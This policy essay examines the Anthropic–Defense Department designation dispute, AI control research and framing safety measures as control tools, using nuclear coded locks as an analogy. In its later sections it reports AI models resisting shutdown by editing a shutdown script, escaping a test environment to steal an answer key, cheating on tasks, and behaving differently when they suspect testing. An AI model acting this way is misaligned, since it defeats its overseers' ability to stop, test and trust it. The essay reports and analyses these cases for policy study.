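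The appeals court also rejected the retaliation claim. In a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without suffering for it, and that the department acted only when the negotiations failed. His point about the timing is fair, but it is harder to reconcile with Michael's memorandum, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown.

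Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the law at deceptive acts, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms, and warned that any company replacing Anthropic would face the same threat if it disagreed with the department.

The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, and Lin's ruling against the other designation also stands. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

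### A limit on use or a limit set by a supplier

The Defense Department had accepted the same two limits until late 2025, so the dispute does not simply prove that it refuses limits on itself. An "all lawful uses" clause also leaves in place any limit that Congress enacts. The department has restrained itself before with a directive on autonomous weapons, adopted in 2012 and revised in 2023, that requires commanders and operators to be able to exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

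Hegseth most clearly rejected a private company's right to set the limits. The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief on the government's side, made this argument without accusing Anthropic of bad intentions. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* contends that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that any supplier that can withhold a technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk.

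The argument is strong, but it does not apply to the locks. Kennedy ordered them as commander in chief, and military headquarters kept the codes, so officers who resented the locks could not complain that a manufacturer was deciding when they could fire.

Objection to a supplier's veto doesn't fully explain the government's response, because the department could have avoided the veto by buying from someone else, as Amodei had suggested. Hegseth instead tried to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor. His January memorandum also had a section dismissing "utopian idealism" in the department's approach to responsible AI, so he was probably hostile to this sort of restriction as well as to a supplier imposing it.

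Two groups of former officials filed briefs supporting Anthropic, one made up of former service secretaries and retired senior officers and the other of former national security officials. Neither group had to run the department in 2026, but their briefs suggest that security professionals did not all oppose the limits.

### Research on controlling the AI system itself

Measures that restrain the AI system have met far less resistance. In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan for keeping the United States ahead in AI. The plan mostly recommended removing regulation and building data centres, but one section called for breakthroughs in three areas of safety research.

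*Interpretability* research studies which internal processes lead an AI model to a given answer. *Robustness* research aims to keep a model working properly when someone gives it misleading or hostile inputs. *Control* research seeks to prevent a model from doing serious harm even if it is trying to, for example by having another system check its actions before they take effect.

The plan justified this work on military grounds. Developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, so they cannot confidently predict what it will do next, which makes it hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan proposed a research programme led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range military research, with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre. It also proposed events at which academics would test AI systems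 for several properties, including "use control", a phrase it did not define and may not have borrowed from nuclear engineers.

The same lack of predictability came up in the Anthropic case. At the argument in May 2026, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Action Plan treated this unpredictability as a reason to study AI models, while the judges saw it as a reason to let the department exclude a supplier it did not trust. Amodei had earlier cited it as a reason not to let Claude use deadly force alone. All agreed on the technical problem, but only Amodei concluded that the department should do less with the model while it remained unsolved.

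A research programme is easy for an agency to accept because it brings money, could produce a more useful tool, and doesn't require anyone in the field to stop doing anything. The plan also only made recommendations, and Congress would have to provide any new money. A better test of whether an agency will accept control measures would be a case in which researchers concluded that a model was too unpredictable for some task and a commander wanted to use it anyway.

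### The renamed safety institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute after Britain hosted an international summit on the subject in November 2023. In 2025, both governments removed the word "safety" from their institutes' names.

Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept its work on whether AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. It also gained a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. The institute also kept its research on AI systems that might escape human control. That July it launched a £15 million fund for work on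 alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend.

The work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute changed before its name did. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions for the institute's outside research partners dropped references to "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", and added a priority on reducing "ideological bias". In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

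The American centre kept its voluntary agreements with AI companies and continued to test for dangers involving cyberattacks, biological weapons and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked it to examine foreign AI systems, including for back doors, and to oppose foreign regulation he considered burdensome to American companies. Within two months of that request, a Chinese regulator accused an American company of hiding back doors in its chips.

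In both Britain and the United States, officials dropped work on fairness and kept work on weapons and hostile actors. Renaming the institutes made the remaining work easier to describe as national security, but most of that work already existed. Only the British government clearly expanded research on AI systems acting against human intentions soon after renaming its institute. The main US commitment to such research came from the Action Plan and was addressed mostly to DARPA.

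### Limits on others and limits on oneself

| Measure | Who is restrained | Who asked for it | Who objected | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks on exported chips | Foreign owners of American chips | Members of Congress from both parties | Nvidia and its trade association; China objected to alleged back doors | Probably in the defense bill, but not yet law |
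| Remote limits on exported chips | Foreign owners of American chips | Policy researchers | Nvidia | No requirement; the bill's supporters say it excludes kill switches |
| Ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The Defense Department | Anthropic | Hegseth, Michael and Trump | Department accepted it until late 2025, then excluded Anthropic; courts are divided |
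| Research on interpretability, control and robustness | AI systems | The White House | No prominent opponent | Recommended in the Action Plan of July 2025 |
| Security testing at the renamed institutes | AI developers and their models, by voluntary agreement | The British and American governments | People who wanted work on bias and fairness to continue | Continued under new names, with work on crime or foreign AI added |

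Judging by these cases, officials have accepted limits on other people and on AI systems more readily than limits on themselves. Similarly, the American armed forces accepted coded locks more readily on nuclear weapons assigned to allies than on their own.

The evidence is weak, though. If officials were as likely to accept a measure as to resist it, whoever it restrained, the pattern above would occur by chance one time in eight, given one case each for foreigners, the department and AI systems. Counting every row of the table as a separate case would not make the evidence much stronger, because the rows are related and most of the decisions came from one American administration within about a year.

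The cases also differ in who sets the limit and what burden it imposes. Anthropic's terms are the only measure that a private company tried to impose on the government, and the only one that would have stopped an agency from doing something it might want to do. Either fact could explain the resistance to them. Chip makers and sellers would bear most of the burden of location checks, and they resisted too, so the more general rule may be that organizations oppose limits that burden them.

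Publicity also distorts the sample, because outsiders hear about the limits that agencies fight in court but seldom about those they accept quietly. Without the lawsuit, few people would know that the Defense Department had worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for more than a year.

A more informative case would be a limit on the department's use of AI that Congress or the president imposed and the department's own officers enforced. Kennedy imposed a similar limit on nuclear weapons when he ordered locks for American weapons in Europe, which the armed services resisted but eventually installed.

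## Whether to offer AI safety measures to security agencies as control tools

Advocates who want a defence or intelligence agency to adopt an AI safety measure can describe it as protection against accidents or as a control tool that lets the agency decide who may use a technology and how. Officials seem to accept limits on other people more readily than limits on themselves, so the control description should be more persuasive. Writers on AI safety disagree about whether advocates should use that description.

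### Supporters and critics of the control argument

Judd Rosenblatt is an executive at AE Studio, which builds AI products and studies alignment, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. In *AI Is Teaching Itself Survival Instincts In Order To Escape Human Control*, Rosenblatt (2025) wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the country that learns to keep AI aligned will have AI that "fights for its interests with mechanical precision". His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it as alignment work, and it made ChatGPT possible. In *Can the U.S. Trust AI With National Security?*, Rosenblatt and Berg (2025) applied the argument to defence, drawing on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's lesson that hoping to keep things under control is not a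 plan.

Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu make a more careful case in *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security. They start from the Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They don't dispute the need for speed, but they argue that AI models have so far mostly been too weak for consequential military work. As the models improve, they expect lack of trust to become the main obstacle and the advantage to go to whoever can field systems they can rely on.

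The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, tailored its case for mandatory off-switches to the White House. In its advice on the AI Action Plan, it presented them as a way of "protecting the presidency from loss of control".

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West think this kind of argument has already done harm. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", meaning replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that make it easier to rush AI into military use. They want governments to set risk thresholds instead. Carl Walske's 1968 numerical limits for nuclear weapons were roughly this kind of threshold.

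Deogin (2024), in *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects to the national security framing itself. The essay replies to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who predicted a government-led race to build superhuman AI. Deogin argues that such predictions help create the dangerous world they describe. He relies on the work of Nathan Sears, who concluded that governments failed to remove several threats to human survival in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's.

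Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, has moved between these positions. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, he doubted that politicians wanted to treat AI as a security matter. He pointed out that President Trump talked almost entirely about civilian benefits and risks when presenting Stargate, a $500 billion private investment in computing for OpenAI. By the summer of 2026, in *Locked Down*, he thought government control of the most advanced AI was coming whatever anyone said. He advised advocates to work with the trend ("good advocacy is securitisation-compatible") while keeping some of the authority away from the intelligence agencies.

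### How well the history of the locks supports each argument

Supporters of the control argument can point out that Kennedy ordered the locks only eighteen months after the Joint Committee inspected the NATO bases, while Iklé's 1958 proposal, which rested on the risk of accidents and unbalanced individuals, had produced no such order. This is good evidence that a control argument can get a safety measure adopted despite a reluctant military. It is weaker evidence that the argument was decisive, because Iklé wrote before anyone had built a suitable lock, and by 1962 Sandia had a cheap one. After the order, the armed forces took more than a decade to comply.

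The inspection may have mattered as much as the argument, because it gave members of Congress something alarming to describe. *On using crises to shift political will for AI* recommends that advocates publicize AI incidents that would persuade even a non-technical sceptic who cares about national security. The essay's nuclear precedent is poor. It credits the recent memory of nuclear war with the rapid creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but governments founded the agency 12 years after Hiroshima and opened the treaty for signature 23 years after.

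Recent events fit the advice better. The July 2025 Action Plan did not require off-switches. A year later, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into an outside company's systems to steal an answer key. The National Interest's *When It Comes to AI, Why Is ‘Out of Control’ the Goal?* (2026) used the incident to argue for stronger federal oversight. So did *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, had introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require leading AI companies to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their advanced models in an emergency.

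Supporters can also argue that a lock works whatever its buyer's motive, since it stops both a disloyal ally and a frightened lieutenant. This is true of the hardware, but the buyer's motive influences which weapons get locks and who holds the codes.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) extends the point to rivals. It cites American cooperation with the Soviet Union on permissive action links and suggests that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer out of self-interest. However, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) draws on a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding to argue that sharing a complex safety technology requires a good deal of trust between the two countries, because the close technical cooperation involved can expose sensitive information. If Rosenblatt is right about human feedback, AI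 adds another difficulty, because a method that makes a rival's model more obedient will often make it more useful too.

The critics' best-supported claim is that an agency's fears determine where it uses a safety measure. In 1963 the National Security Council sped up the locks for NATO weapons, while under the Minuteman memorandum in The President and the Bomb, locks for missiles in the United States had to wait. Technical doubts may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it.

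Officials who are offered a safety measure may also replace the fear behind it with their own. *AI Regulation is Unsafe* describes a Senate hearing in May 2023 where Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called "my biggest nightmare".

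Critics are also right that hazards the buyer does not fear can go unaddressed for a long time. Accident protection was still far from complete in 1990, although the locks probably caused little of that delay. The history therefore supports the narrower claim that winning an argument about control does not ensure accident prevention. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised a similar worry when Britain renamed its AI institute. "Security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers things faulty in themselves, such as a badly designed aircraft.

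The evidence that agencies leave controls switched off in practice is weaker. The best-known example, the story that the Minuteman codes were all zeros, is disputed. The bypass switch on the B61-5 bomb is a stronger example, but it disabled a device meant to prevent accidents rather than control who could use the bomb.

The critics' last claim is that people who are restrained stop trusting whoever supplied the restraint. The nuclear evidence for this is thin. Officers resented the locks for years, but neither they nor the allies had another source for most of the weapons. AI buyers have more choice. China responded to talk of tracking chips by questioning Nvidia about back doors. Gregory's *From oversight to coercion* reports that after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the Pentagon instead. So the claim is probably truer of AI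 than of nuclear weapons.

### When a safer system raises the total risk

A control can make each system safer and still increase the number of accidents if the agency responds by using many more systems. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investing in safety can raise overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Suppose an agency runs 100 AI systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. It should expect one accident a year. A new control then halves the risk per system, and officials trust it enough to deploy 300 systems. The expected number of accidents rises to 1.5 a year. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

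| Situation | Systems | Risk per system per year | Expected accidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Control halves the risk; systems triple | 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 |
| Control halves only the risk of misuse, which is half of the total; systems triple | 300 | 0.75% | 2.25 |
| No control; systems double anyway | 200 | 1% | 2 |

If a control removes a fraction *e* of the risk per system and the number of systems grows by a factor *k*, the total risk changes by a factor of *k*(1 − *e*). Total risk is therefore unchanged when *k* = 1/(1 − *e*). Doubling the number of systems cancels out a control that halves the risk per system, and a tenfold increase cancels out one that removes 90 per cent of it.

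The last row of the table shows why only the growth that the control causes should count. If the agency would have doubled its systems even without the control, then the 1.5 accidents a year with the control should be compared with two a year without it, so the control has reduced the risk by a quarter. If *k*₀ is the growth without the control and *k*₁ is the growth with it, the control reduces total risk when *k*₁/*k*₀ is less than 1/(1 − *e*).

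Something like this happened with the locks. The Kennedy administration planned to raise the number of warheads in Europe for allied forces from about 500 to roughly 1,580. If the promise of locks caused all of that growth, the locks had to cut the risk per warhead by about 68 per cent to keep the total risk from rising. They could not have done so at first, because the warheads were to go out before the locks were ready. But the United States had already promised many of those warheads to its allies, and Kennedy might have sent them anyway. Nobody knows how much of the growth the promise of locks caused, so we can't tell whether the locks raised or lowered the total risk during those years.

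Each accident could also become more harmful. CNAS expects that agencies confident in a model's alignment would give it more data, more authority and direct access to command systems or the internet. If this doubles the harm from each accident, the agency with 300 systems should expect three times as much total harm as it did originally.

The calculation leaves out the benefits of deployment. A military that fields more reliable AI might deter an attack. It might also shoot down fewer of its own aircraft than it does now; American Patriot missile batteries shot some down in 2003. An official could accept 1.5 accidents a year for those gains, but a safety advocate who had promised fewer accidents would still have been wrong.

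### Where the comparison with warheads breaks down

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many use that history as a source of warnings or concepts rather than as a model to copy. The comparison can therefore be useful despite large differences between the two technologies. Several of those differences matter, however, for anyone who hopes to copy the coded lock.

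A warhead does nothing until someone arms it, so its lock only had to prevent arming until the crew entered the code. A control on an AI agent has to keep working for as long as the agent does, because an AI system is useful only when it acts. The agent may also get around the control, which a warhead cannot do. In an experiment that Rosenblatt describes, OpenAI's o3 model edited a script in 79 of 100 trials so that the script could no longer shut the model down. When researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, it still disobeyed 7 per cent of the time. Rosenblatt calls this a survival instinct and also reports a more mundane explanation, that training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles, but the cause matters less to the operator than whether the shutdown works.

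Newer models still have this problem. In July, CNAS (2026) reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI, had found cheating in at least one in six of the models' successes on its hardest tasks. The OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment that summer used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and were loose for four days, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

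AI controls are also harder to test than coded locks. An engineer could test a lock by trying to pick it, as John Kane did at Sandia, and it worked the same way whether or not it was being tested. An AI model, however, may behave better when it suspects a test. *Off Target* notes that in some of Anthropic's alignment tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of suspecting it was being tested more than 80 per cent of the time, up from less than 10 per cent for the previous model. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more often.

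Software can also be copied. The government could count its warheads and fit a lock to each, but anyone who obtains an AI model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can make unlimited copies and retrain them to remove the safeguards. As Leicht points out, this is why safeguards that satisfied the administration for one of Anthropic's models would not work for a model that anyone can download.

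Ownership is the difference that matters most to the control argument. By 1962 the government already owned American warheads, so describing a lock as a control tool gave it no new authority over private citizens. Most advanced AI, however, is built and owned by private companies. Scholars use the term "securitization" for persuading people that an issue is an urgent threat to their survival and justifies going outside the usual rules. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that this can succeed even if the threat is not real, and that governments can use it to excuse authoritarian measures. An advocate who tells an intelligence agency that AI is dangerous and needs control may therefore persuade the agency to take over the technology, whether or not it adopts the safety measure.

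One difference between nuclear weapons and AI favors the control argument. Sandia needed one kind of hardware to stop unauthorized people and another to survive fires, but CNAS observes that many of the same tools can detect both a model that an enemy has tampered with and a model that has gone wrong by itself. An agency that buys a monitoring system because it fears Chinese sabotage may also prevent some accidents. Not every control has this benefit, since a location check on a chip reveals nothing about the model running on it.

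### Control of the machine and control of people

Safety researchers usually use "control" to mean that people can direct and stop an AI system. An official may take it to mean that an agency can use the system to direct other people, and phrases like Rosenblatt's about AI that fights for a nation's interests encourage that reading.

The coded lock could only withhold a weapon. Firing the weapon still took custodians, a crew and a chain of officers, any of whom could refuse. An AI system that reliably obeys can replace people who might have refused. Dario Amodei objected to using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans partly on similar grounds, since an AI system can read more than analysts ever could.

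*The Alignment Trap* therefore asks whether some safety measures might help concentrate power dangerously. Two readers made good points in reply. One wrote that spreading power among many AI systems would not protect humanity if the systems themselves took over. The other agreed that controllable AI could put great power in the hands of the most ambitious people to get it first, but thought many of the alternatives were worse. These are reasons to keep working on controllable AI, but not to give one agency all the control.

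After the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, Patel (2026) asked in *The most important question nobody’s asking about AI* whether an AI system should be aligned to the company that made it, its user, the government, or values of its own. He rejected complete control by either companies or the government, and ranked mass surveillance as only the tenth most frightening thing a government could do with complete control of AI. He put his hope in political norms like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, backed by competition among many powers. That taboo has held since 1945, but it forbids a single conspicuous act, whereas a norm against misusing obedient AI would have to cover many small acts that outsiders might never see.

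Leicht's more practical remedy is for civilian agencies, Congress and independent testing organizations to share the work, because once information about AI models becomes secret, intelligence agencies can claim that only they are qualified to judge it. The military headquarters that held the unlocking codes for nuclear weapons faced little outside scrutiny. The main source of it was the Joint Committee, which had learned about the alert aircraft by going to look.

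### Questions for a safety advocate

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, writes that what matters in government control of AI is how the government gets involved, on what terms and for what purpose. An advocate considering the control argument can ask about those terms before making the offer.

1. Whom does the measure restrain? If it restrains only foreigners or contractors, the agency will probably accept it, but the agency's own mistakes will remain. The advocate should ask for the agency's systems to be on the list from the start, as American weapons in NATO were in Kennedy's order.
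2. Does it also reduce accidents? The advocate should be able to name an accident that it would have stopped. The coded lock passes this test for accidental launches but not for fires. If the answer is no, accident prevention needs its own budget and its own sponsor.
3. Who holds the keys? A password, a shutdown command or the right to approve exceptions can all serve as a key. If the operators hold it, the measure restrains outsiders but not them. If one office holds it, that office gains power over everyone who depends on the system.
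4. Who checks that it is switched on? The checker should not work for the people who find the measure inconvenient. Careless checking can also make things worse. *Off Target* warns that if the government penalizes models whose written reasoning shows bad intentions, developers may train the models to hide the intentions. It recommends exercises in which a team plays the part of a misbehaving model and tries to get past the agency's safeguards.
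5. Will it justify wider use? If so, the advocate should estimate how much of the growth the measure would cause and compare it with the break-even figure. Agreeing in advance on a limit to the number of systems, or to their authority, is better than hoping for restraint later.

The AI Kill Switch Act does fairly well on some of these. It would restrain AI companies and, through them, their models. It could limit the damage from an accident if someone noticed in time and the model had not copied itself elsewhere. The companies would maintain the switch, but whoever could order them to use it would have power over every business and agency that relied on the model. A separate Moran bill would require companies to report serious incidents and dangerous capabilities to the Commerce Department within seven days. This would help regulators learn from failures, but it would not confirm that a switch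 works before anyone needs it. An agency could easily cite a working switch as a reason to give a model more freedom.

### An objection from the locks themselves

The coded locks would have done badly on most of these questions in 1962. Officials had not settled where the codes would be, the locks did little about crashes and fires, no independent body was responsible for checking them, and the promise of locks helped justify sending out more warheads. An advocate who insisted on good answers might have talked Kennedy out of the order, or given the Joint Chiefs more time to resist it. Yet the locks were worth having, because engineers improved them for decades and they eventually covered weapons that Kennedy's order had left out.

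The objection is stronger for AI because advocates have so little bargaining power. The Defense Department has already decided that moving slowly is the greater risk, and it will deploy AI whether or not safety researchers approve of the terms. If researchers withhold a useful control until the terms are right, the department may go ahead without it. If the number of systems will grow with or without the control, even a modest reduction in risk per system is a gain.

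This is a good reason not to treat the questions as conditions that every measure must meet. Kennedy could postpone deciding where to keep the codes because headquarters could move a code without rebuilding the lock. An advocate can likewise accept a control whose keys are held by the wrong people if someone can reassign them later. The question of wider use is harder to postpone, because an agency that has tripled its systems and reorganized its work around them is unlikely to withdraw them if the control turns out to be weaker than promised.
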